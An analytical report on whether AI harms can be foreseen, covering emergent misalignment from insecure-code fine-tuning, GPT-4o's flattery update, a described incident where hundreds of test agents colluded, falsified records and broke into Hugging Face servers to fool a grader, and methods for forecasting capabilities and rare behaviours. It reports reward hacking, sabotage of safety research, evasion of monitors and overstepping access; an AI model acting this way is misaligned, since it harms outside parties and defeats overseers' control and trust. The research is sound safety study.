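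There is some reason to doubt Kolt and colleagues' comparison of a model gaining new abilities to water freezing or boiling. Water changes at a definite value of a single quantity, temperature, whereas the "size" of a language model stands for many things that change together, including the content of its data. Krakauer and colleagues also say it isn't clear that a model has distinct phases. Kolt and colleagues' argument about feedback doesn't depend on the comparison, because house prices can respond to a program's predictions even if nothing inside the program has changed state.

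Calling AI a complex system, or its abilities emergent, isn't enough to show that impact statements can't anticipate harms. A complex system may have a simple description that supports good predictions, as a liquid does. But researchers have found very few such descriptions for large language models, so authors can rarely use one when they write an impact statement.

### Sharp curves and unmeasured abilities

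A sharp rise in a model's performance can be predictable, although people arguing about emergence often treat sharp curves as unpredictable. The curve of p^10 is steep, but anyone who knows how p improves with a model's size can calculate where it will rise. A sudden improvement surprises people if they measured only the final score, or if they had no model close enough to the threshold to learn from. Whether developers can find better early signs depends partly on forecasting methods.

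An ability that improves gradually can also surprise people if nobody measures it. Language models got better at making recommendations as they grew, but nobody knew this until someone tested them. A dangerous skill could also improve a little with each new model and go unnoticed while the models' makers publish scores for other skills, such as mathematics and translation.

These two kinds of surprise affect different parts of an impact statement. If researchers already test an ability, authors can name the kind of harm it might do, and a sudden rise in performance mainly makes the date uncertain. But authors may not think of the harm at all if nobody has tested the ability, even when it improves steadily. A better formula for extrapolating performance won't help them then. They would need to try the model on more kinds of task, or ask people who would think of different ones.

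## Which unexpected behaviours mattered for harm, and had anyone predicted them?

Most surprises in trained models, such as an ability to add three-digit numbers, do no harm. The critics' argument against impact statements depends on surprises that do cause harm and that nobody foresaw. Four cases from 2022 to 2026 help to test whether such harms were foreseen. In one, researchers found that a language model could predict which criminal defendants would reoffend, but with a racial bias. In another, training a model to write faulty code made it give malicious answers in ordinary conversation. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT flatter its users, and in July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers.

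### What safety researchers had already warned about

Two papers older than all four cases show what worried safety researchers at the time. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, which they defined as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". They listed five problems:

- side effects that the designers did not want;
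- reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers meant;
- goals that are too expensive for people to check often;
- dangerous experiments while a system is learning;
- distributional shift, when conditions in use differ from those in training.

Their main example was an imaginary cleaning robot that might push its mop into an electrical outlet while trying out quicker ways to mop, as *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) recounts.

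In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) warned that designers of large models often don't know what their models can do, and that some abilities are discovered only after release. They expected systems to exploit flaws in any measurable proxy for what people want, including human approval. They thought it conceivable that future agents would learn to hide their behaviour from monitors. They also warned that machine learning could make hacking much easier for people without special skills.

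Jacob Steinhardt, who helped to write both papers, gave a more general warning the same year in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (Steinhardt, 2021). He argued that emergence could quickly make machine learning systems look different. He and his colleagues were setting problems for other researchers to solve, so their warnings are of little help with dates or probabilities.

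### A language model that predicted reoffending

American officials have used a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another offence within two years. ProPublica, a news organisation, published data on more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, including their COMPAS scores and whether they reoffended. It reported that the scores were inaccurate and racially biased. Researchers later asked people with little or no experience of criminal justice to predict reoffending from short descriptions of defendants, and these predictions had similar faults.

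In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues gave the same descriptions to language models of several sizes. Nobody had built these models to assess defendants, but their accuracy rose with size. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for COMPAS.

The bias rose too. A false positive here is a person wrongly predicted to reoffend. With COMPAS, the false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.92 times the rate for white defendants. With the largest language model, the ratio was 1.5 when the description left out the defendant's race and 2.21 when it was included. The model still produced fewer false positives than COMPAS in both groups. Ganguli and colleagues caution that this kind of data often contains measurement errors, which limits what the figures can show about real courts.

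The experiment harmed nobody, but an official might ask a general-purpose chatbot for such a judgement when its makers have never checked how it answers. Critics had already argued that machine learning should not be used for this task at all, and ProPublica had described the bias, so an author writing about a language model could have named the kind of harm. The new element was that the harm might come from a program that had picked up the ability as a by-product.

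It is also doubtful that this was much of a surprise. Ganguli and colleagues chose the task because its dangers were obvious and would make their point clearly. They had the harm in mind before they ran the test, so the experiment doesn't show that the harm was hard to think of.

### Malice after training on insecure code

Companies often fine-tune a finished model by training it a little more on examples of one task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report fine-tuning a model on bad code. They expected it to learn only that task, but found that such training can lead to broad misalignment. They released the first results in February 2025.

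The researchers collected 6,000 programming requests that did not mention security. They paired each with an answer consisting only of insecure code, with no comment to warn the user. After training on these examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote insecure code for more than 80 per cent of new requests, as intended. The researchers then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o rated how harmful the answers were, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones.

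About 20 per cent of the answers were misaligned, meaning contrary to what the model's makers wanted. They included dangerous advice, praise for Nazi ideology and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate reached about 50 per cent with GPT-4.1, a newer model, and was close to zero with weaker models. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

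They ran three controls to find out which part of the training mattered:

| What the model learned from | What it tested | Similar wide misconduct? |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code | Whether any training on code has this effect | No |
| The same insecure code, but requested by the user, for example for teaching | Whether the code itself is enough | No |
| Examples of complying with harmful requests | Whether the model had only lost its safety training | No |

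Training on the same code did no such damage when the user had asked for it, so Betley and colleagues suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than their content. They got a similar result without code, by training on lists of numbers written by a model told to be evil, though the effect was weaker unless the questions resembled the training examples.

Owain Evans, one of the researchers, said in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, that he knew of no theory that predicted this result. His team had also run "a little survey", asking people to predict the outcome without revealing that the team already had a surprising result. The respondents did not expect what the team had found. Evans did not say how many people took part or how the team worded the questions. The survey is decent evidence that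 the result surprised most researchers, but it can't show that no competent person could have predicted it.

Some earlier work came close to predicting this. Qi and colleagues warned in the title of a 2024 conference paper, which Betley and colleagues cite, that fine-tuning compromises a model's safety "even when users do not intend to". This kind of damage was therefore already known. But models trained to comply with harmful requests do comply with them, whereas the models trained on insecure code usually still refused such requests and misbehaved in response to innocent ones. The 2016 list also fits poorly, because this model learned exactly the task its trainers set and did not cheat.

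Other researchers have questioned the measurements. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a single rate of misalignment depends on the judge, the cut-off and the questions, and can conceal which behaviours have changed. *Position* (2026), which argues that research on misalignment needs stronger evidence, reports an experiment with training data that expressed unusual but harmless tastes. The judge counted 54 of 918 coherent answers as misaligned after training on unusual aesthetic preferences, and 47 of 1,039 after training on a preference for toilet humour and the like. These rates of about 5 per cent suggest that a low rate of misalignment can occur without malicious training data and may partly reflect how researchers score answers. They are well below the 20 and 50 per cent that Betley and colleagues found, although the judge was a different model.

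These studies record no injury from emergent misalignment, and Betley and colleagues say that their questions may not predict whether a model would do harm in practice. But the effect has now appeared outside artificial training data. Evans describes in the interview with 80,000 Hours how researchers at Anthropic, another AI company, let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks during fairly realistic training. The model then misbehaved in other ways, and tried to sabotage safety research when they set it to work on real code. Anthropic also found some unintended misalignment in models that it had trained to answer every request and that its own staff were using. Researchers have since begun trying to predict such effects from the training data, as in *Alignment Forecasting* (2026).

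### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as correctness and safety. In April 2025 OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company expected a fairly subtle change and did not announce it in advance.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that flattered users and also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.) OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April, saw by the 27th that something was wrong and started to withdraw it on the 28th.

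OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A few days later, it added that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked like an improvement when it tested them separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

OpenAI missed this partly because none of its required pre-launch tests measured flattery. Its standard evaluations of behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But that trial had the same weakness as the training, because both relied on what pleased people at the moment. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned with its tone and style than with flattery. The company weighed their unease against the good results and launched the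 model, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

OpenAI accepts that such behaviour can endanger people's mental health. In one case, someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations about going hungry, and it supplied them, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in *The User Is Always… a Genius!* In its account, OpenAI doesn't estimate how many users received replies like this or say whether anyone was harmed.

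GPT-4o's sycophancy was the least surprising of the four cases. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues had described human approval as a proxy that systems could game by deceiving people. They also cited platforms that had maximised clicks as a proxy for enjoyment and addicted many of their users. By 2024, Sharma and colleagues had published a study of sycophancy in language models. OpenAI had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for the model discouraged flattery.

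OpenAI says it was slow to recognise how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of even a year earlier. An author who predicted that the model would flatter users, but not this use, might still have underestimated the harm, because flattery matters much more to someone in distress than to someone who wants help with a spreadsheet.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

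An AI agent is a model that carries out a task on a computer over many steps, without a person directing each one. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its agents could break into software. It ran them without some of the safeguards its public products have, to find out the most they could do. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access.

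METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had contacted each other and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. It estimates that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the website for sharing models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and got credentials for the company's internal messaging system. Some private test data ended up in a public collection. Agents later gained control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI's customers lost no data.

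The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the program marking their test and find a way to fool it. They did not need to steal the answers, which METR found they had worked out within hours. But many of the agents most involved had tasks that were impossible to solve as set, and they assumed the program would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

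METR's investigation had limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents, which METR calls often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long records. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it.

OpenAI describes the agents' attempts to cheat as reward hacking, a problem it traces back a decade to a program that played a boat-racing game. The program scored points by repeatedly hitting the same targets and never finished the race. Hendrycks and colleagues had used the same example in 2021. Much closer to the event, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. These included escapes from test environments and attempts to hide what the agents had done, according to The Decoder's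 *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

OpenAI also had signs internally. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a shared message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July security staff responded to a related breakdown, but the people in charge did not know about the board or did not grasp what it meant, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's technical report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI already used software to monitor the reasoning of many of its agents for signs of misconduct, but not during these tests. The company believes the software's current version would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

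Some features of the attack surprised specialists. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra lists five things she had wrong when she joined METR's investigation. She had expected a few agents, acting more or less separately, and had assumed they were after the answers. She did not expect them to exchange so many messages, to risk failing their own tasks to help the others, or to work so hard at falsifying the records of what they had done. Cotra studies such behaviour for a living, and she made these guesses after OpenAI had announced the break-in. She already knew that agents had attacked Hugging Face, but she still misjudged the attack's size, its motive and how much the agents cooperated.

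### Right about the kind, silent about the date

The table compares the warnings with the events.

| Case | Had someone named the kind? | Had someone described how it would come about? | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting reoffending | Yes, for specialised programs such as COMPAS | Only in part: the general-purpose model was new | None, since it was an experiment |
| Malice after insecure code | In part: fine-tuning can weaken safety | No | No injury reported |
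| Flattery in GPT-4o | Yes | Yes, apart from the particular mix of changes | Dangerous replies; number of people affected unknown |
| Hugging Face | Yes: cheating, evading monitors, hacking | In part: large-scale cooperation surprised specialists | Private data and credentials taken |

Of the four cases, only emergent misalignment can fairly be called unforeseen, at least in the form that Betley and colleagues found. It surprised researchers most, but it has no reported victims. The two cases that affected people outside a laboratory, flattery and the break-in, began with behaviour that safety researchers had described years before. Four cases can't establish a pattern, and emergent misalignment may yet do serious harm, but these cases don't support the critics' premise that the gravest harms come from behaviour nobody foresaw.

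A critic could answer that naming the general kind of behaviour is too easy, because the details made the break-in dangerous. Several hundred agents working together can get into a well-defended company, whereas a single agent looking for a shortcut is a nuisance. This objection has some merit, since Hendrycks and colleagues treated proxy gaming, covert behaviour and cyberattacks under separate headings, and a reader in 2021 would have needed some imagination to combine them in one event.

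By the spring of 2026, a competent person could have warned that agents under test might attack an outside company to improve their scores. Researchers already knew that agents cheated, sometimes escaped from their test environments and were becoming good at breaking into computers. In 2016, the harm was probably not foreseeable in that form.

Nobody could have learned from the older warnings when to expect trouble. Reward hacking was a real risk throughout the ten years after Amodei and colleagues named it, but for most of that time its effects were little worse than badly steered boats. Cotra's warning after the attack is easier to check. She thinks that within six months leading agents will probably be able to keep an unauthorised copy of themselves running inside an AI company. She specifies the kind of danger, how it would arise, roughly how likely it is and when to expect it, although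 it may be hard to tell whether agents could do this if none has tried.

### Could a general warning have guided an author?

A warning helps an author if it changes what the author does or writes. "Avoid side effects" hardly does, because it applies to nearly every system and so doesn't help to distinguish a dangerous project from a safe one. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) discusses the 2016 paper's example of a robot that might break objects such as vases, and notes that a complex environment contains too many kinds of "vases" for a programmer to penalise the loss of each one. An author trying to list every harm faces much the same difficulty.

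The warning about human approval is much more useful because it links a specific choice, training a model on what people say they like, to a specific result, that the model will learn to please them at the expense of the truth. Anyone who planned to train on thumbs-up ratings could have seen that the warning applied to them and measured flattery before and after training. OpenAI knew enough to do this in April 2025 but added such a test only after withdrawing the update.

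The warning about reward hacking falls somewhere between the two. If the makers of a hacking test had read it before writing an impact statement, they could reasonably have predicted that agents would try to cheat, particularly on tasks with no honest solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym before the incident, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. An impact statement with the warning "agents may look for ways around an impossible task, including outside the test" would have identified the right kind of risk, even if nobody could have guessed that Hugging Face would be the victim.

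It is harder to say what could have prepared an author for emergent misalignment. Before 2025, a careful researcher who fine-tuned a model might have written that its behaviour on other tasks was untested. That statement names no harm, but it is honest. It might have prompted someone to ask the model a few unrelated questions, and Betley and colleagues needed only eight to show the misalignment.

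In the flattery and break-in cases, the lack of a clear report to decision-makers was a bigger problem than their lack of foresight. Testers had noticed that GPT-4o felt wrong, and weeks before the attack, a team at OpenAI had seen agents communicating. A written warning would have helped only if it had reached someone who had the authority to stop the launch or the test and was willing to use it.

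### Why surprises are easier to remember

People choose cases like these because they are surprising, so the cases are a poor guide to how often models behave unexpectedly. Predictions that come true attract less attention. Ganguli and colleagues, for example, also measured the toxicity of their models' writing, meaning how rude, disrespectful or unreasonable it was. Toxicity rose smoothly with model size, and another team had found a very similar trend. A developer could have used the results from smaller models to make a fair guess about the toxicity of the next one. A collection of surprises would omit this result, although offensive text can harm people whether or not anyone expected it.

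The search for earlier warnings has the opposite bias, because some entry in a long list of hazards will usually seem to fit what happened. Hendrycks and colleagues also wrote about volatile markets, hidden triggers planted in training data and people spending less time together. Almost anyone who lists many hazards will look perceptive if they are credited with predicting flattery and cheating and the rest of their list is ignored, so judging the foresight of Hendrycks and colleagues means checking all of their warnings, including those that nothing has yet borne out.

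When people act on a warning, there may be no visible sign that it was correct. OpenAI says it has invested heavily in finding and blocking the simpler ways its models cheat, such as looking up answers on public websites. Each one it catches is a harm that somebody predicted correctly and that was never recorded in an incident database.

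## Can such behaviour be forecast from smaller models and early tests?

Researchers have forecast some abilities of larger models quite accurately from smaller ones. They can also estimate, more roughly, how often a rare behaviour will occur once millions of people use a model. Both kinds of forecast fail often enough to need checking, and they work only for behaviour that somebody has thought to measure.

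OpenAI reported an early success in 2023, saying it had predicted some of GPT-4's test results from much smaller models. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* that OpenAI did not publish its method and admitted it could not predict certain abilities.

### Measuring success rates too small to notice

Hu and colleagues tried to make such forecasts openly. A small model that scores zero on a test may still succeed once in 10,000 attempts, and a developer who can measure that rate can watch it grow. Their method, PassUntil, works as follows:

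1. Choose questions whose answers software can check, such as programming problems.
2. Have the model answer each question repeatedly until one or two answers pass, or until it has made about 100,000 attempts.
3. Divide the number of passes by the number of attempts. One pass in 20,000 attempts gives an estimated success rate of 1 in 20,000.
4. Do the same with models of several sizes, fit a curve and extend it to a larger model.

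The curve comes from the scaling law. If the loss on every token of the correct answer falls towards zero at the same rate as models grow, the chance of a completely correct answer is

P(N) = exp(−c N^(−α))

Here N is the number of parameters, and c and α are positive constants that researchers fit to the task. Every tenfold increase in N shrinks the logarithm of P by the same proportion. If the logarithm halves each time, P becomes its square root, so a success rate of 1 in 10,000 rises to 1 in 100, then 1 in 10, then about 1 in 3. On an ordinary test of 100 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero and the largest about 32, which would look like a sudden jump. Yet researchers who had measured the first two rates could have calculated the other two.

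Hu and colleagues trained two series of models on different data. They used models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the success rate of a model with 2.4 billion. Their best method fitted a separate curve to each question and used the loss on the correct answer to help with questions that small models hardly ever got right.

| Task | Predicted success rate | Actual success rate | Relative error |
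|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, first series | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| Programming, second series | 4.402% | 4.279% | 2.9% |
| Questions about dates | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Naming a film from emojis | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The paper's abstract gives only the first of these errors, by far the smallest. A simpler method, with one curve for each task, was off by 9 to 21 per cent, though it did better on the films. The larger model was only 1.6 times the size of the largest one used for the forecast. The results are impressive for such low success rates, but they don't show that the method works for models much larger than those used for the forecast.

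In five of eight tasks with deliberately strange patterns, success rose faster than the formula predicts. In the other three, the smallest models never succeeded within the limit, so there were too few points to check the formula properly. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task and that a better one takes over as the model grows, though they call their own test of this idea superficial. If the idea is right, a curve fitted to small models may describe a mechanism that large models no longer use. The forecast would then be too low, which is a more serious error than a forecast that is too high when the ability is dangerous.

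PassUntil also doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, because guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time, which hides any small improvement.

### Predicting one ability from others

Few researchers can afford to train a series of models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead collected the scores of 77 models that other people had published, from 21 families, on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, programming and other skills. They applied principal component analysis, which replaces many related scores with a few combined ones. Three combined scores accounted for about 97 per cent of the variation between models. The first, a rough measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80 per cent.

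To forecast success on a new task, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve linking weaker models' combined scores to their success on that task. They then put a stronger model's combined scores into the curve. Companies differ in how much ability they get from the same computing power, so a curve based on computing power alone fits poorly across model families. Combined scores avoid this problem and let researchers use dozens of models instead of the three to five in a typical family. With that many data points, some apparent leaps turn out to be steep but smooth increases.

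Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 weaker models and tested them on 30 stronger ones. The tasks included four that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The forecasts were much more accurate than those based on computing power. For the two arithmetic tasks, Ruan and colleagues left out more of the stronger models when fitting the curve, because so many could already do the sums that the forecast would otherwise have been trivial.

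They also published their fitted curves in May 2024, checked them that September against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters, and report that the predictions held up. This is better evidence than the first test because they could not have adjusted the curves to suit models that did not yet exist. They had less evidence for agents. They predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from weaker models, but the test covered very few cases because they had held back only the best tenth of the models.

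The method needs a model's scores on ordinary tests, so someone must have trained the model already or must guess them. It is most useful to a developer who has run cheap tests on a new model and wants to predict the result of an expensive one. It also needs some weaker models that do slightly better than chance on the task, because otherwise there is no trend to extrapolate.

### Bringing an ability forward

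Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, dealt with this harder case. Fine-tuning a small model on examples of a task can make an ability appear that would otherwise appear only in a larger model. The more examples the researchers use, the weaker the model can be. They took copies of a model saved at different points in its training, fine-tuned them on different numbers of examples, and found the loss at which scores began to rise. They described how this point moves with the formula

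E(D) = k (log D)^α + C

E is the loss at which the ability appears, D is the number of examples, and the other letters are constants to fit. To predict when the ability will appear without fine-tuning, the researchers reduced D to the few examples that a user might put in a prompt.

The researchers fitted the formula to copies of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value. They then removed the later copies to see how early they could forecast the ability. On MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects, they could predict it from models trained with about a quarter of the computing power needed for it to appear. The result was similar for school mathematics, except that one forecast failed while earlier and later ones succeeded. On tests of grammar and common sense, they needed models trained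 with about half the computing power at which the ability appears.

Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that they could not check. Even the largest of Meta's LLaMA 2 models, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16 per cent of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming test. Snell and colleagues predicted that the ability would most likely appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Checking this would require training a much larger model on the same data. They counted an error of 0.1 in loss as a success, but the gap between 70 and 325 billion parameters corresponded to a difference in loss of only 0.15, so a forecast that met their standard could still be far off in model size.

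A fourfold lead is short, and Snell and colleagues compare it with OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4, which were made using a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. But OpenAI was extending trends in abilities that smaller models had already begun to show. An author worried about a dangerous new ability is more likely to face the case Snell and colleagues studied, where every existing model still fails.

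### How often these forecasts fail

Researchers who develop a forecasting method may choose tasks that suit it. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) instead examines all 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how many followed a simple trend. In that study, other researchers had trained models of many sizes and related their task scores to their loss. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of the tasks, or 39 per cent. On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend or jumped suddenly.

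This figure is the share of tasks that fit one kind of curve, and the share of correct forecasts could be higher or lower. Some of the sudden improvements fitted an S-shaped curve, which Ruan and colleagues might have been able to extend. The figure also leaves out a more hopeful finding from the original study, that the average over dozens of tasks was easier to predict than any one of them. Forecasting the average helps a company decide whether a larger model is worth the money, but it won't show whether the model can help someone make a poison.

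Lourie and colleagues also found that a trend may depend on details of the experiment. They compared two projects that had used ten of the same tests. On a test of common sense, scores followed a clean trend in one project but went up and down in the other. The projects had used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. Even changing the text used to measure the loss could change which of two training datasets looked better. Lourie and colleagues had data from only two projects and accept that better techniques may solve some of these problems. Until then, they advise researchers to check for a trend in their own setting before relying on it.

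*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) shows that one reason multiple-choice scores are hard to predict is that they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 40 per cent. If it divides the rest equally among three wrong answers, each gets 20 per cent and the model chooses correctly. If it puts the whole 60 per cent on one wrong answer, it chooses that one.

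They measured this effect in five families of models. For about 90 per cent of the questions in a science test, the logarithm of the probability of the right answer was closely correlated (above 0.75) with computing power. Once they compared the right answer with the wrong ones on offer, this held for only 40 per cent. Marking each answer as right or wrong weakened the relationship further. The Brier score, which gives partial credit, did not restore it, so the choice between threshold and smoother metrics is only part of the problem.

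These errors don't cancel out over many questions either. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong answer separately, but at any given probability of the right answer, the probability of a wrong one could vary by several powers of ten. Their explanation covers only multiple-choice tests, not failures on tasks where a model writes its own answer.

Newer work has not settled this question. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes results on individual tasks as mixed and says that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity but do not remove it. It also reports a more encouraging finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, that loss corresponds to ability as long as the training data stay the same, even if the model's size and design change. Developers therefore have some reason to trust a forecast for a larger version of the same model, but less if they change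 the data, which they may well do to improve the next model.

### Watching the network during training

All these forecasts use a model's outputs. Researchers can also look for gradual changes inside the network that occur before its outputs change. They call a quantity that tracks these internal changes a progress measure.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied grokking, the late change from memorising to generalising, in small networks that learned to add numbers the way people add hours on a clock, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. They found that the trained network treated each number as an angle and used trigonometric identities to combine the two angles into a single rotation.

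Once they knew this, they could measure how much of the mechanism was present at earlier stages. They found that the network first memorised the examples, then gradually built the general mechanism, and finally removed what it had memorised. The mechanism was growing throughout the long period when the network's answers to new questions seemed not to improve, so someone with the right measure could have predicted the change.

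However, the researchers got the right measure from a network that had already learned the task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research, describes this as typical. Researchers derive a measure from the finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier stages of training. According to the review, they have demonstrated this technique most completely for grokking. A developer could perhaps reuse a measure from one model to watch the next, but only if both learned the ability in the same way. Even models that differ only in their random seed can learn different rules.

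### From a small test to millions of users

A model can also surprise its makers without getting larger or learning anything new, because more people use it. Suppose it does something harmful on average once in every million queries. A test of 10,000 queries will miss this behaviour about 99 per cent of the time, since 0.999999^10,000 is about 0.99. If the public then sends the model 100 million queries, the behaviour will occur about 100 times.

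The makers of a model can conclude very little about rare behaviour from a test that finds none. If they see no cases in 10,000 queries, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 300 in a million, which would still allow up to about 30,000 cases in 100 million queries. They would need about 3 million queries to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a one-in-a-million behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that safety tests typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in public use answer billions a day.

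Jones and colleagues get more information from each query by measuring how close it came to producing the behaviour. They call this its elicitation probability. A query that produces a refusal 999 times out of 1,000 will usually look safe if a tester tries it once, but its elicitation probability is 0.1 per cent. They use these probabilities as follows:

1. Choose a behaviour, a way to recognise it and a set of queries like those the public will send.
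2. Estimate the elicitation probability of every query, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of one particular harmful answer.
3. Take the ten highest probabilities and plot them against how rare they are in the set.
4. Extend the trend to the number of queries expected after release.

The last step relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate the worst flood in a thousand years from a few decades of records. The trend has the same form as Hu and colleagues' curve, with the number of queries in place of the model's size. If the most dangerous of 100 queries works once in 100 million attempts, and the most dangerous of 1,000 works once in 10,000 attempts, the method predicts that the most dangerous of 10,000 queries will work once in 100 attempts, and the most dangerous of 100,000 once in 10.

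Jones and colleagues tested the method on instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the probability for the most dangerous query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. About 72 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability, but the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponded to a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the rest must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms.

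The direction of the errors also matters, because a developer who underestimates a risk may release a model that should have been withheld. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries instead of focusing on the worst ones.

For most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. This takes little compute, but a model could give real users the same information in many different words. In a smaller and more realistic test, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a revealing keyword. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5. The method also correctly predicted, 75 per cent of the time, when the worst query would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

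Jones and colleagues also tested the forecasting method on behaviour that no user had asked for. They gave a model 100,000 different instructions about its role, such as medical or sales assistant, and then asked multiple-choice questions about whether it would seek power or avoid being shut down. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. They acknowledge that a model's choice between two written options may be a poor guide to what it would do in actual use.

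The largest increase in queries in these experiments was about a thousandfold, whereas going from a test of 1,000 queries to a billion would be a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue, but checking this would be extremely expensive. They also assumed that the public would send the same kinds of query as the testers. Attackers change their methods when one fails, and other people find new uses, as they did when they began asking ChatGPT for personal advice. A forecast that is accurate for last year's queries could therefore miss harms from new kinds of query.

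*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), a more recent paper, also applies extreme value theory but extrapolates much less far. It estimates the risk of each query and then predicts the chance that an unseen query will exceed a given level of risk. The test used 7,725 queries (309 questions, each worded 25 ways), and the researchers used 30 per cent of them to predict the risk in the rest. The result supports the approach for queries much like those already tested, but the test conditions were very different from those of a public release.

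### Somebody has to name the behaviour first

Each method begins with a behaviour that somebody has already chosen, as the table shows.

| Method | What researchers need before they can forecast |
|---|---|
| Very large samples (Hu and colleagues) | A task with answers that software can check |
| Scores of public models (Ruan and colleagues) | Results on the task from many weaker models |
| Fine-tuning (Snell and colleagues) | Hundreds of examples of the task |
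| Progress measures (Nanda and colleagues) | A network that has learned the task, and an account of how it works |
| Extreme values (Jones and colleagues) | Queries that might produce the behaviour, and a way to recognise it |

This requirement would not have prevented a forecast of flattery in GPT-4o, because the behaviour already had a name. OpenAI could have written queries from people in distress and estimated how often the updated model would encourage them to do something rash. The requirement would have been a serious obstacle with the model that turned malicious after training on insecure code. A team using any of these methods would probably have measured how often the model wrote insecure code, which its trainers intended it to do. Even with the right questions, tests on smaller models would have given little warning, because weaker models hardly showed the effect.

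The break-in at Hugging Face falls between these cases. Researchers could have estimated how often a single agent tries to cheat, since that was a known problem. But hundreds of agents worked together in the attack. Someone could have forecast that only by first thinking of the possibility and then running large groups of agents many times. A test with three or four agents might never have shown it.

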